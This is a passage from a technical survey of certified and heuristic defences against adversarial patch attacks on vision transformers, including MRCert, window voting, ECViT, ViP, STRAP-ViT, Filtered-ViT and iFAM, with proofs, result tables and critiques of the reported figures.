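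MRCert avoids the problem by no longer requiring all predictions to match the unmasked one. It chooses a label as follows:

1. If every two-mask prediction matches the unmasked prediction, return that label.
2. Otherwise, look for a mask whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label stays the same when any two further masks are added. If there is one, return its label.
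4. Otherwise, return the unmasked prediction.

The conditions for a certificate are stricter. If the label came from step 1, every three-mask prediction must match it too. If it came from step 2, at least one mask's label must stay the same when any three others are added. MRCert doesn't certify labels from steps 3 and 4.

To see why a certificate from step 2 can be trusted, let i be the mask whose label z survives any three others. Let x be the clean original, which differs from x̂ only inside one allowed square, and let c be a mask that covers this square. With i and c both in place, x and x̂ are identical. On the clean image, z therefore survives the addition of any two further masks to that pair. (If i and c are the same mask, any other mask can complete the pair.)

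MRCert must then also return z for x. If step 1 returns a label for x, that label must match the prediction under i and c, which is z. If step 2 or 3 returns a label, it must stay the same when i and c are added, so it is also z. The pair meets the condition in step 3, so the system never reaches step 4. A similar argument applies to certificates from step 1.

The certificate guarantees that the label is the one MRCert would have returned for the clean original, provided the image contains at most one adversarial patch of the allowed size. The label can still be wrong if MRCert mislabels the original.

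A developer can check in advance which clean images keep this protection under attack. If the model predicts the correct label for a clean image under every combination of up to four masks, MRCert returns that label with a certificate for every attacked version of the image. Zhou and colleagues call such images round-trip certified. On ImageNet, 38.7% of images are round-trip certified for a 16-pixel adversarial patch and 15.6% for a 32-pixel one.

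Using up to four of PatchCleanser's 36 masks at once would give 66,711 combinations, so Zhou and colleagues ran MRCert on the PatchCURE network with strips in the first six layers. Certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one GPU, or about 2.4 seconds per image.

The strips also limit the size of adversarial patch that round-trip certification can handle. A 16-pixel square can touch two strips, so four masks can hide eight of the 14 strips. A 32-pixel square can touch three, so four masks can hide 12. With a 48-pixel square, four masks can hide the whole image, which makes round-trip certification impossible with this network.

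Zhou and colleagues tested MRCert on attacked versions of 500 randomly chosen ImageNet images. They ran the attack with full access to the underlying network but without accounting for the recovery rule.

| Result on the attacked images | MRCert, 16 pixels | PatchCURE, 16 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels | PatchCURE, 32 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label returned | 62.4% | 67.6% | 49.0% | 62.2% |
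| Correct label with a certificate | 44.2% | 12.8% | 24.8% | 0% |
| Correct label with a certificate, where the attack changed the unmasked prediction | 35.1% | 0% | 24.8% | 0% |

The last row leaves out images on which the attack failed. At 16 pixels, the unmasked network still classified 14.6% of the images correctly, and these account for all of PatchCURE's certificates. At 32 pixels, every attack succeeded, so each system has the same figures in the last two rows.

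The 35.1% and 24.8% come from one attack and could be lower under a stronger one. The round-trip figures are the guaranteed minimum and should be compared with the second row, which counts all attacked images. In that row, MRCert's 44.2% and 24.8% are above the minimum of 38.7% and 15.6%, as the proof guarantees apart from sampling error.

PatchCURE returned the correct label more often than MRCert, by 5 points at 16 pixels and 13 points at 32. MRCert is therefore the better choice only if the user can act on the certificate, for example by accepting certified labels automatically and sending the other images to a person. At 32 pixels, that person would have to check about three-quarters of the attacked images.

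## Voting over small visible windows compared with masking small regions

PatchCleanser and its successors hide a small part of the image and classify the rest. An older design shows the network one narrow window at a time and takes a vote over all the windows. An attacker who controls one small region can affect only some of the windows, and so cannot overturn a large enough majority. Both designs can certify recovery, and comparing them shows how much a defence gains from letting the network see most of the image at once.

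### How the vote works

*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced window voting, which the literature calls derandomized smoothing. An earlier defence classifies an image many times, each time from a few pixels chosen at random. The paper uses blocks or columns of pixels instead, because scattered pixels are more likely to include part of an adversarial patch. If the attacker controls a 3×3 square in an 8×8 image, four random pixels include an attacked one 46% of the time, while a 2×2 block touches the square 25% of the time. Blocks and columns also have so few possible positions that the defender can try them all, which makes the guarantee exact rather than probabilistic.

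The version with columns works as follows:

1. Keep a column of the image that is b pixels wide and as high as the image. Hide everything else and classify what remains.
2. Repeat this for every starting position, one pixel at a time. Columns that run past the right edge continue on the left, so an image w pixels wide gives w votes.
3. Return the class with the most votes. In a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

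An adversarial patch m pixels wide touches Δ = m + b − 1 of these columns. The other votes can't change, because their columns contain none of the attacker's pixels. At worst, the attacker takes Δ votes from the winner and gives them all to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2Δ. If n_c(x) is the number of votes for class c, the label c is therefore certain to survive if

n_c(x) > n_c'(x) + 2Δ for every other class c'.

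For a 224-pixel image, a 32-pixel adversarial patch and columns 19 pixels wide, Δ is 32 + 19 − 1 = 50, so the winner must lead by more than 100 of the 224 votes. Three invented images show what this requires:

| Votes for cat | Votes for dog | Other votes | Lead | Worst case after an attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 165 | 40 | 19 | 125 | cat 115, dog 90 | yes |
| 150 | 60 | 14 | 90 | cat 100, dog 110 | no |
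| 120 | 15 | 89, at most 15 per class | 105 | cat 70, dog 65 | yes |

The last image is certified with barely more than half the votes because the other votes are spread across several classes. If they all went to one class, the winner would need at least 163 votes.

The rule is cautious because it assumes that all 50 columns the attacker can reach voted for the winner. With 19-pixel columns, it cannot certify any image against an adversarial patch 94 pixels wide, because the patch reaches 112 columns and the required lead exceeds the number of votes. PatchCleanser still certifies 20.5% of ImageNet images against a 112-pixel patch.

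Levine and Feizi also let a window abstain. A class gets a vote only if its score exceeds a threshold, so a window can vote for no class or for several. On MNIST validation images, this raised the best certified accuracy against a 5×5 adversarial patch from 22.2% to 53.2%. Many columns of a digit image are entirely black, and without a threshold they all vote for some arbitrary class. On CIFAR-10, where every column shows something, the gain was less than one percentage point.

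Window voting certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 test images against a 5×5 patch, nearly twice the 30.3% certified by Chiang and colleagues' earlier defence. On ImageNet, it certified only 13.9% of images against a 42×42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6%.

### Columns work better than squares

The window can also be a square, with one position for every pixel of the image. An adversarial patch then overlaps the window at (m + b − 1)² of these positions. On MNIST, the best square window certified 44.0% of the validation images, nine percentage points fewer than the best column. Salman and colleagues also found that squares certified fewer images than columns on ImageNet, by up to 5 percentage points with their largest ViT.

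Columns probably do better than squares because they cross the whole height of the scene, so they are more likely to include part of the object. Against a 32-pixel adversarial patch, a square window 75 pixels wide and a column 19 pixels wide both require a lead of about 45% of the votes. The square shows more of the image (5,625 pixels compared with 4,256), so visible area doesn't explain the difference. Levine and Feizi saw a similar effect on MNIST, where their network classified columns much more accurately than squares with slightly more pixels.

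### Replacing the ResNet with a ViT

Salman and colleagues kept the voting rule but changed the network. They fine-tuned ResNets and ViTs on 19-pixel-wide columns of ImageNet images and measured certified accuracy against a 32-pixel adversarial patch. WRN-101-2, a wide ResNet, has 126 million parameters, compared with 86 million for ViT-B.

| Network | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, voting | Certified accuracy | Seconds for 1,024 images |
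|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 79.9% | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| WRN-101-2 | 78.9% | 61.4% | 28.1% | 694.5 |
| ViT-B | 81.8% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |

The 13-point gap in certified accuracy between ViT-S and ResNet-50 overstates the effect of the architecture, because ResNet-50 needs wider columns in training. With 37-pixel columns, its certified accuracy rose to 27%, while ViT-S gained only about one point from a better width, which narrowed the gap to 6 points.

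The ViT is faster because it drops the tokens for image patches outside the visible column. A 19-pixel column touches two or three of the 14 columns of image patches, so the ViT processes at most 42 of the 196 image patches for each vote. The ResNet processes the full image, most of it blank, for every vote.

Using only every tenth column cut ViT-B's time further, to 3.2 seconds, compared with 0.95 for the undefended network. Certified accuracy fell only from 38.3% to 36.9%. If the columns start t pixels apart, an adversarial patch touches at most ⌈(m + b − 1)/t⌉ of them, which is 5 here. The formula in Salman and colleagues' appendix has t in place of b in the numerator, but their results fit the version with b.

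The bound also requires equal spacing all the way round the image, but the image's 224-pixel width is not a multiple of 10. If the columns start at pixels 0, 10, and so on up to 220, and wrap around the edge, the last gap is only four pixels. A 32-pixel square at the left edge then touches six columns instead of five. A step of 8 pixels avoids the problem because 224 is a multiple of 8.

In a voting defence, wider windows give the network more context but also let the attacker influence more votes. When Salman and colleagues widened ViT-B's columns from 19 to 37 pixels at test time, clean accuracy rose from 69.3% to 73.2% because more windows voted correctly. Certified accuracy stayed at 38.2% because the lead needed for certification rose from more than 100 votes to more than 136. On CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, certified accuracy fell steeply once the columns were wider than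 4 pixels.

### Training a ViT for narrow bands

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Practical Certifiable Patch Defense with Vision Transformer*, tried to get more out of each window through training. Their model, ECViT, learns to classify an image and to reconstruct hidden parts of it at the same time. Reconstructing a whole picture from one thin band is too difficult to learn at once, so training has three stages:

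1. The network sees about 60% of the image and reconstructs all of it.
2. It sees a band covering 30% and reconstructs the surrounding 60%.
3. It sees only a band of the final width and reconstructs the surrounding 30%.

The targets for the reconstruction are not pixels but the tokens that another pretrained network computes from the intact image.

ECViT also computes the votes from all bands in a single pass through the network. It cuts the image into adjacent bands and lets tokens attend only to tokens in the same band. Shifting the bands covers the remaining positions, so an image w pixels wide with bands b pixels wide takes b passes instead of w. For 37-pixel bands, that is 37 passes instead of 224. The saving over token dropping is modest, because a 37-pixel column touches only three or four of the 14 columns of image patches. Processing 224 such columns separately therefore takes about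 as much work as 52 full images.

On ImageNet, the base-size ECViT with 37-pixel bands reached 78.6% clean accuracy and 41.7% certified accuracy against an adversarial patch covering 2% of the image. These are 5.4 and 3.5 points higher than the ViT-B of Salman and colleagues with the same band width. The small ECViT had higher clean accuracy than their ViT-S (69.9% compared with 67.1%) but slightly lower certified accuracy (29.7% compared with 30.7%).

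On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report a larger benefit for the small model, whose certified accuracy against a 4×4 patch rose from 51.8% to 65.1%. But their baseline was weak, since Salman and colleagues had already reached 63.8% with a ViT-S and ordinary fine-tuning. The reconstruction task therefore seems to help large networks more reliably than small ones.

### One framework for masking and voting

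*ViP* (Li, Zhang and Xie) describes detection by masking and recovery by voting as two uses of the same operation. In both, the defender hides some tokens, classifies the image, and repeats this with other tokens hidden. The two differ in how many of the predictions the attacker can influence.

- For detection, one prediction out of the attacker's reach is enough, so the defender can hide very little each time.
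- For recovery by vote, the attacker must reach fewer than half of the predictions, or no lead can be large enough. The defender therefore has to hide most of the image each time.

PatchCensor's masked predictions therefore can't simply vote, since a 32-pixel adversarial patch may reach all but one of them.

Larger square masks don't solve this. A square mask 200 pixels wide leaves a fifth of the image visible, but a 32-pixel adversarial patch still shows in 21,615 of the 50,176 possible views, so the winning class needs a lead of 86% of the votes. When only a 24-pixel column is visible, the required lead is 49%. For this reason, Li and colleagues use square masks for detection but full-height bands for recovery.

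They use a masked autoencoder as the backbone for both tasks because it was pretrained on images with most patches missing. They report certified accuracy about 2 points higher than Salman and colleagues in recovery, and up to 16 points higher than the earlier ViT method in detection. The backbone is the main change to the recovery design, so better pretraining probably accounts for most of the 2 points.

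The framework can also test for two separate adversarial patches using fewer masks. If masks may wrap around the edges of the image, one 10×10 mask can cover any two 3×3 blocks in a 14×14 grid. There are 196 such masks, compared with 10,296 pairs of 3×3 masks. However, each 10×10 mask hides 51% of the image, while a pair of 3×3 masks hides at most 9%.

CrossCert (2024) combines two complete defences. According to Zhou and colleagues, it detects attacks by comparing the outputs of different recovery methods. Its voting component also works as a recovery defence by itself.

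### When the object is small

A narrow window may miss a small object entirely. Huang and colleagues tested this with the shrunken and padded CIFAR-10 pictures described earlier, and compared PatchCensor with window voting and PatchGuard. PatchGuard uses a convolutional network whose features each depend on a small region, and masks the region that argues most strongly for a class. The table shows certified accuracy against a 5×5 adversarial patch:

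| Width of the picture in the 32-pixel frame | PatchCensor | Window voting | PatchGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 88.9% | 51.9% | 53.2% |
| 28 | 84.5% | 42.2% | 44.7% |
| 24 | 77.9% | 31.0% | 33.2% |
| 22 | 71.5% | 23.2% | 28.7% |
| 20 | 66.6% | 1.0% | 10.8% |

PatchCensor certifies detection, while the other two certify recovery, so the gap reflects both the effect of context and the fact that detection is easier to certify. PatchCensor also used a pretrained ViT-B/16, and window voting used a ResNet that Huang and colleagues trained from scratch. Even on full-size pictures, clean accuracy was 98.8% for PatchCensor and 83.4% for window voting.

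The sudden drop for window voting between 22 and 20 pixels may be caused by columns that show only padding. The columns were 4 pixels wide, so Δ was 8 and the winner needed a lead of more than 16 of the 32 votes. When the picture is 20 pixels wide, 23 columns touch it and nine show only padding. If those nine all vote for the same wrong class, the correct class can lead by at most 23 − 9 = 14, even if every other column is right. At 22 pixels, the maximum lead is 25 − 7 = 18, which is just enough.

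Letting columns abstain when they show only padding would remove this limit. The drop to 1.0% may therefore be due more to blank padding than to small objects, and real photographs rarely have a blank background.

Huang and colleagues also sorted ImageNet photographs by how much of the image the object's bounding box covered. For the fifth of photographs with the smallest objects, PatchCensor certified 51.0%, PatchGuard 18.7% and window voting 11.0%. Their figures for ImageNet as a whole are 67.2% for PatchCensor without fine-tuning and 14.0% for window voting. In relative terms, certified accuracy on small objects was about a quarter lower for PatchCensor and a fifth lower for window voting. The comparison is rough because the test images differ, but it doesn't suggest that small objects in ordinary photographs hurt window voting disproportionately. The researchers suggest that networks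 trained on ImageNet may also rely on texture, which a narrow window can show.

They also observed that when window voting labelled a CIFAR-10 image correctly but couldn't certify it, the runner-up was often a similar class, such as cat for dog or truck for car. This bears more directly on the loss of context. A strip of fur or metal fits either class, so the votes split and the correct class's lead shrinks.

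### Comparing recovery with recovery

In their MRCert paper, Zhou and colleagues give results for both designs on clean ImageNet images with a 32-pixel adversarial patch. All five methods certify recovery.

| Method | How it chooses the label | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, ViT-B | vote | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| ViP | vote | 70.8% | 41.4% |
| CrossCert, voting component | vote | 71.4% | 41.2% |
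| PatchCURE | up to two masks at once | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | up to four masks at once | 81.3% | 39.5% |

Zhou and colleagues copied the first two rows from the original papers and ran the other three methods on the same base model, so the fairest comparison of the two designs is between CrossCert's voting component and PatchCURE. PatchCURE, which uses masking, has 10.0 points more clean accuracy and 12.2 points more certified accuracy. The methods differ in both decision rule and visible area, but these are linked, because a vote can give a guarantee only if each window is small.

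Masking small regions leaves much more of the image visible than voting over small windows does. Two of PatchCURE's masks together hide at most six of the 14 vertical strips of image patches, so at least 57% of the image remains visible. Each 19-pixel-wide column used by Salman and colleagues shows 8.5% of the image.

PatchCURE doesn't make full use of the scene either, because its early layers restrict attention to strips. PatchCleanser, which has no such restriction, certified 62.1% with a fine-tuned ViT-B/16. This suggests that letting tokens attend across the scene from the first layer helps further, although the networks were trained differently.

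Better training for narrow windows reduces the gap in clean accuracy but not the gap in certified accuracy. ECViT, which is missing from the table, comes within 3 points of PatchCURE's clean accuracy but remains almost 12 points behind in certified accuracy. A vote returns the right label if the correct class gets more votes than any other class. A certificate requires the correct class to lead by nearly half of all the votes, so it also depends on the many windows that show little of the object.

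MRCert's figure is low for a different reason. It uses the same network as PatchCURE and is just as accurate on clean images, but its certificate is stricter because it must also hold for images that already contain an adversarial patch.

### Where windows still win

Window voting can also give such a certificate, which PatchCURE can't, and it needs no extra predictions. If an image's top label leads by more than 2Δ votes, changing one square can't change that label. Restoring the original pixels in the attacker's square is one such change, so the clean image must get the same label.

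A clean image keeps this protection under any attack if its lead exceeds 4Δ, since an attack can remove at most 2Δ. In the example with 19-pixel columns, that means more than 200 of 224 votes. Zhou and colleagues tested how many images keep their certificate with CrossCert's voting component:

| ImageNet, clean images | Voting, 16 pixels | MRCert, 16 pixels | Voting, 32 pixels | MRCert, 32 pixels |
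|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 71.4% | 81.3% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| Certified accuracy | 50.9% | 57.8% | 41.2% | 39.5% |
| Certified under any attack too | 30.5% | 38.7% | 12.1% | 15.6% |

Voting is ahead only in ordinary certified accuracy at 32 pixels, where it leads by 1.7 points. On CIFAR-10 at the same size, voting leads by 1.2 points in certified accuracy and 0.4 points in the stricter measure, but its clean accuracy is 8.3 points lower.

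A clearer advantage of voting is that the defender doesn't need to know the size of the adversarial patch when classifying the image, whereas masking requires choosing the masks for a maximum size first. The votes don't depend on an assumed patch size, and the lead determines how large a patch the label can withstand. In the example with 165 votes for cat and 40 for dog, the lead of 125 guarantees the label against any square patch up to 44 pixels wide. Levine and Feizi also found that the best column width hardly depended on the patch size, so one trained network can be used for many sizes.

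Columns also cover some shapes that small masks can't. The proof depends only on the width of the attacked region, so a certificate for a 32-pixel square also covers a strip 32 pixels wide and as high as the image, or 14% of the image's area. The certificate doesn't cover a horizontal strip across the full width, even one that is a single pixel high, because it touches every column. Rows would cover that strip but not the vertical one. On MNIST, the share of images certified was about 8 percentage points lower with rows than with columns.

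## Masking only the tokens that look suspicious

Exhaustive masking and window voting classify each image dozens or hundreds of times because the defender doesn't know where the adversarial patch is. The defender can instead estimate its position from the image and suppress only the tokens there. This takes one or two passes through the network, compared with PatchCensor's 145 for a 32-pixel adversarial patch. But the attacker's pixels then influence the mask, so the proof of non-interference no longer holds.

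### When the image chooses the mask

A typical defence of this kind has four steps:

1. Give every token a score for how suspicious it is, such as the share of attention it receives.
2. Compare the scores with a threshold, usually one that few tokens of clean images exceed.
3. Suppress the tokens above the threshold.
4. Classify the image again without them.

If the scores come from inside the network, step 4 has to start again from the input, because the visible tokens already contain information from the suspicious ones.

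Let S(x) be the set of tokens that the defence selects for image x, and let f(x, S) be the prediction with the tokens in S masked. The defence returns f(x, S(x)). Suppose the selection for an attacked image x' includes every token that the adversarial patch touches. By non-interference,

f(x', S(x')) = f(x, S(x'))

The attacked pixels no longer enter the second pass, but S(x') can differ from S(x), so the attacker can influence which masked version of the clean image the network classifies. If the selection misses an attacked token, this equation no longer holds.

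An invented example shows both problems. A photograph of a heron is split into four patches, and the attacker controls the one that shows sky. The defence masks every token that receives more than 0.40 of the class token's attention in a late layer.

| | Head | Wing | Branch | Sky | Masked | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | none | heron |
| Attack draws attention to the sky | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.80 | sky | heron |
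| Attack also raises the head's score | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.45 | head, sky | stork |
| Attack stays below the threshold | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.36 | none | stork |

The defence works as intended in the second row. In the third, it removes the sky completely, but the sky's pixels still change the label because they cause the defence to remove the head too. In the fourth, the defence misses the attack.

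The attacker's control depends on how the defence calculates the scores. If the scores come from attention in a late layer, one corrupted token can change all of them, because that attention depends on the whole image. If each score depends only on the token's own image patch and the threshold is fixed, the attacker can't change the scores of clean tokens. This rules out the third row but not the fourth. A rule that always removes the K highest-scoring tokens gives the attacker slightly more control, because an attacked token that enters the top K pushes another token out.

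A proof would have to cover every selection the attacker could cause. If the attacker could make the defence remove any four of ViT-B/16's 196 image patches, there would be about 60 million masks to check, compared with PatchCensor's 144. The proof would also have to show that no harmful adversarial patch escapes selection.

Attackers already target such selection mechanisms. *A Survey of Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer* (2026) covers attacks on ViTs that drop tokens to save computation. One target, Adaptive Token Sampling, ranks tokens by the attention they receive from the class token and keeps only some of them. These attacks are meant to slow the network down rather than change its label, but they also exploit the fact that the choice of tokens depends on the input.

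*Adversarial Attention Deficit* studied deformable ViTs, in which the image determines where each token attends. Existing attacks on conventional ViTs didn't transfer to them, mainly because of this dynamic selection. The researchers then developed attacks that manipulated the selection. A defence that chooses its mask from the image could likewise stop existing attacks but fail against one designed for it.

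### Attention as a warning sign

A corrupted token often has to attract a lot of attention to affect the rest of the image, so several recent defences score tokens by the attention they receive and suppress those with abnormally high scores. Smoothed Attention, by Gu and colleagues, instead discourages the model from concentrating attention on any one image patch, without deciding which tokens to remove.

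Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Defending Patched-based Adversarial Attacks for Vision Transformer*, observed that adversarial patches aimed at attention are active in only a few layers. They used their analysis of these attacks to build a defence that detects more than 95% of such patches. An attacker who knows the detector can still look for patterns like those it missed.

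*DetectViT* (2026) compares attention heads to detect backdoors, which an attacker plants in the network in advance so that a trigger in the image later changes the label. In three attacks that used a patch as the trigger, all the heads focused on the trigger region, and a measure of agreement between heads detected the attacks almost perfectly. When a trigger drew the attention of only some heads, a second measure, which compares how concentrated the heads' attention is, detected 96% of attacks with 3% false alarms. *DetectViT* only raises an alarm. Because the signal tended to peak in the deeper layers, a defence that used it to choose a mask would have to run most of the network before starting the masked pass.

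High attention also occurs without an attack. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, 2023) found that ViTs focus too much on very few tokens, which it calls token overfocusing. A low threshold may therefore remove tokens that the network needs on ordinary images, while a high one may miss an attack that draws only a moderate share of the attention.

Marchiori Pietrosanti, Rossolini and Buttazzo (July 2026) reported in *Adversarial Decoys* that an attacker can draw high attention scores away from the harmful region. In tests on ImageNet with several ViT architectures and attacks, the attacks kept much of their effect when this was done. A defence that removes the tokens with the most attention may then remove harmless ones and leave the harmful ones visible. Marchiori Pietrosanti and colleagues conclude that the amount of attention is a fundamentally limited indicator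 of which tokens are adversarial.

This fits the earlier finding that a corrupted token can also do harm through the content it passes on. Harmful tokens often draw a lot of attention in attacks designed without the defence in mind, but an attacker who knows about the defence has a reason to make them harmful without drawing much attention.

### Transforming unusual tokens

Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *STRAP-ViT*, use a different warning sign. They compare the numbers in each token with those typical of clean images, before the first Transformer layer. A softmax turns the token's numbers into a probability distribution p. The reference q is the average of these distributions over clean images at the same position in the grid. The token's score is

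s = √( H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q) )

H is the Shannon entropy, which is higher when a distribution is more evenly spread. The expression under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The defence selects tokens with scores above a threshold calibrated on clean images. A second setting, K, is the minimum number of tokens to change (2, 4 or 8).

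STRAP-ViT doesn't delete these tokens. It applies up to three transformations to them, choosing which ones and their order at random:

- limiting the token's overall size
- shrinking and shifting its numbers
- turning the numbers into positive values that add up to one, which flattens extreme differences

There are 15 possible combinations. The random choice is meant to prevent an attacker from preparing a pattern that survives the transformation.

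The method needs no training and little computation. It scores 196 tokens of 768 numbers each, so it processes about 150,000 numbers, which is a tiny fraction of the work in one layer of ViT-B/16.

A transformed token stays in the sequence, unlike a masked one, and its content still depends on the attacker's pixels. Non-interference therefore fails even if STRAP-ViT selects exactly the right tokens. If the transformation only multiplies a token by a positive constant, layer normalisation in the first layer undoes this before the layer computes the query, key and value. In that layer, the other tokens then receive the same content from the corrupted token as they would without the defence. The scaling only has an effect afterwards, when the layer adds its output to the token.

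The tests on ViT-B/16 nevertheless show a large effect. Chattopadhyay and colleagues used Brown and colleagues' original attack, LaVAN, which places visible noise away from the main object, and GDPA, a generative attack. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet:

| Attack | Side of the adversarial patch | No defence | STRAP-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.5% | 80.1% |
| Original attack | 40 pixels | 3.6% | 78.8% |
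| Original attack | 50 | 1.2% | 78.3% |
| LaVAN | 40 | 7.4% | 79.2% |
| LaVAN | 50 | 0.3% | 78.5% |
| GDPA | 40 | 31.9% | 77.2% |
| GDPA | 50 | 12.9% | 76.1% |

On Caltech-101, a smaller set of object photographs, accuracy was 88.6% on clean images and 87.5% to 89.4% under the same attacks. With a DINOv2 network, accuracy was 80.6% to 83.9% on attacked ImageNet images, compared with 83.8% for the undefended network on clean images.

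However, some of the reported numbers can't be right. One entry for DINOv2 lists a top-five accuracy of 100.3%. The results for two, three and four adversarial patches per image are all identical to those for a single GDPA patch of 40, 45 and 50 pixels. Only the result for five patches of 25 pixels is different, with accuracy rising from 3.1% to 73.4%, so the evidence on multiple patches is weak.

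It is also unclear how much of an adversarial patch the defence has to change. Chattopadhyay and colleagues say covering half is enough. In the tests with two and three patches, K was 4, and four tokens cover less than a third of the attacked pixels. K is only a minimum, so the threshold may have selected more tokens. If it didn't, those tests covered less than half of the attacked pixels.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also conclude that STRAP-ViT outperforms earlier defences, listing its accuracy as 78.8% and PatchCleanser's as 62.1%. But PatchCleanser's figure is certified accuracy against every possible 32-pixel adversarial patch, while STRAP-ViT's is accuracy under one attack with a 40-pixel patch. It is fairer to compare STRAP-ViT with other uncertified defences against 40-pixel patches, the best of which reached 74.3%. One of these, Local Gradient Smoothing, reached 70.6%, although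 Chiang and colleagues had already largely defeated it with an adapted attack.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested their own adapted attack, which required the adversarial patch to look statistically normal and remain effective under all the transformations. It lowered accuracy by no more than 15% from the clean baseline. If they mean percentage points, accuracy on ImageNet stayed at roughly 65% or higher. This is better evidence than the results in the table, and it suggests that meeting both requirements is difficult. But it gives only an upper bound on the defence's accuracy against the best possible attack.

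### Filtering the pixels before a vote

Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025), in *Filtered-ViT*, clean up the pixels before the image enters the network, then use window voting with a ViT. Their filter replaces each pixel's colour with a weighted median of the surrounding colours, meaning the colour z that minimises

Σⱼ wⱼ ‖z − xⱼ‖

Here xⱼ is the colour of a neighbouring pixel. Its weight wⱼ is larger if the pixel is close and has a similar colour, and if an attention map marks it as important. The filter does this in windows 3, 5 and 7 pixels wide and combines the results, giving more weight to those that fit their surroundings best.

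This removes isolated extreme pixels, but it can't remove the inside of an adversarial patch. A patch covering 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, so for more than half of its pixels, even the largest window contains only colours the attacker chose. The filter can smooth the pattern there but has no clean pixels to replace it with. The attention map may make this worse, because an adversarial patch that attracts attention gets larger weights.

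Khanal and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with LaVAN patches in the corners of the image. Their robust accuracy requires the correct class to lead by more than 2Δ votes, the margin used in window voting. The table compares it with the same measure for Salman and colleagues' ViT, which votes without filtering:

| Adversarial patches | Filtered-ViT | Voting without the filter | Difference |
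|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1% | 53.2% | 43.8% | 9.4 points |
| Two of 1% | 51.9% | 42.5% | 9.4 |
| Four of 1% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 15.1 |
| One of 4% | 36.7% | 35.3% | 1.4 |

The filter helps far more against four small patches than against one large patch of the same total area. This is expected given its small windows, since more of the pixels in a large patch have no clean pixel in their window.

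Placing the patches in the corners also makes the test easier for a defence that votes over columns. The upper and lower patches share the same columns, and the left and right edges are adjacent because columns wrap around. With 19-pixel columns, four corner patches 22 pixels wide touch 62 of the 224 columns. If the attacker spread the patches out horizontally, they could touch 160, and no lead in the vote would be large enough.

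The figures labelled clean accuracy are also hard to interpret. Khanal and colleagues define clean accuracy as accuracy on unaltered images, so the attack shouldn't affect it, yet the reported figure falls from 85.1% with one 1% patch to 67.5% with one 4% patch. The comparison with ECViT is doubtful too, because their paper cites an efficient convolutional ViT from 2025 instead of Chen and colleagues' defence of the same name.

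Once the filter runs before the vote, the vote margin no longer guarantees the label. If the attention map comes from the whole attacked image, the attacker's pixels can affect the filtered colours anywhere, so no column is certain to be clean. If the filter runs without the attention map, each attacked pixel can affect only pixels up to three away, and a defender could restore the guarantee by treating the adversarial patch as six pixels wider. In tests of the filter's components, leaving out the attention map lowered robust accuracy from 51.7% to 48.3%.

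Khanal and colleagues also studied two medical images with natural artefacts. A standard ViT misclassified a pacemaker in a chest X-ray as a lung mass in 74% of trials, compared with 36% for Filtered-ViT. Filtered-ViT also misclassified an imaging artefact in a brain scan as small bleeds less often than the standard ViT (58% compared with 85%). Both of Filtered-ViT's error rates remain high, and two images can't show how the method would perform in a clinic.

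### Selecting the object and masking the background

Choosing a mask based on the image makes more sense when nobody is trying to influence the choice. Networks often learn to use backgrounds as shortcuts, for example by associating dogs with gardens. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) shows a ViT that labels a cat correctly without attending to the cat. The paper's method reduces attention to the background and often shifts it to the object, but doesn't remove the background.

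*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* removes the image background with an attention mask. Its model, iFAM, has two stages. The first processes the whole image and assigns each token either to the background or to one of several object parts, which it learns from class labels alone. The second classifies the image using only the tokens assigned to the object.

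The researchers tested iFAM on images whose backgrounds were misleading:

- **MetaShift** contains cats and dogs. In training, most dogs are outdoors and most cats indoors, while all the test images are indoors.
- **Waterbirds** places water birds and land birds on backgrounds of water or land. Bird and background match in 95% of the training images, and the hardest test images are those in which they don't.
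- **Waterbird200** requires the network to tell 200 bird species apart on unfamiliar backgrounds.
- **SIIM-ACR** consists of chest X-rays for detecting a collapsed lung. A network may respond to the tube used to treat the condition instead of the condition itself.

The next table compares iFAM with PDiscoFormer, the method behind iFAM's first stage. PDiscoFormer applies soft masks to features that already contain information from the background. For SIIM-ACR, the measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where random guessing scores 50.

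| Dataset | Measure | PDiscoFormer | iFAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | accuracy on the hardest group | 75.5% | 88.6% |
| Waterbird200 | accuracy | 76.0% | 86.1% |
| SIIM-ACR | AUC on the hardest group | 48.1 | 65.9 |

On Waterbirds, iFAM reached 97.0% accuracy on the hardest group. ImageNet-9 swaps the backgrounds of ImageNet photographs. Replacing a suitable background with a random one lowered iFAM's accuracy by 2.4 points, compared with 6.0 for a DINOv2 network of the same size.

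Most of the gain comes from adding the second stage. Even with soft masks instead of hard ones in that stage, accuracy was 86.3% on MetaShift and 85.7% on Waterbird200. A little leakage from an ordinary background evidently does little harm, but an attacker could exploit it.

The first stage can make mistakes even without an attacker. When it learned eight parts on MetaShift, one part covered indoor surroundings, which are common in pictures of cats. Accuracy on the hardest group was 78.8%, and removing that part by hand raised it to 81.7%. The researchers also tried moving tokens to the background if their features were unusually far from those typical of their assigned part. This raised accuracy on Waterbird200 by up to 1.1 points. Like STRAP-ViT, this method uses a threshold to identify unusual tokens, but the benchmark images weren't designed to stay below that threshold.

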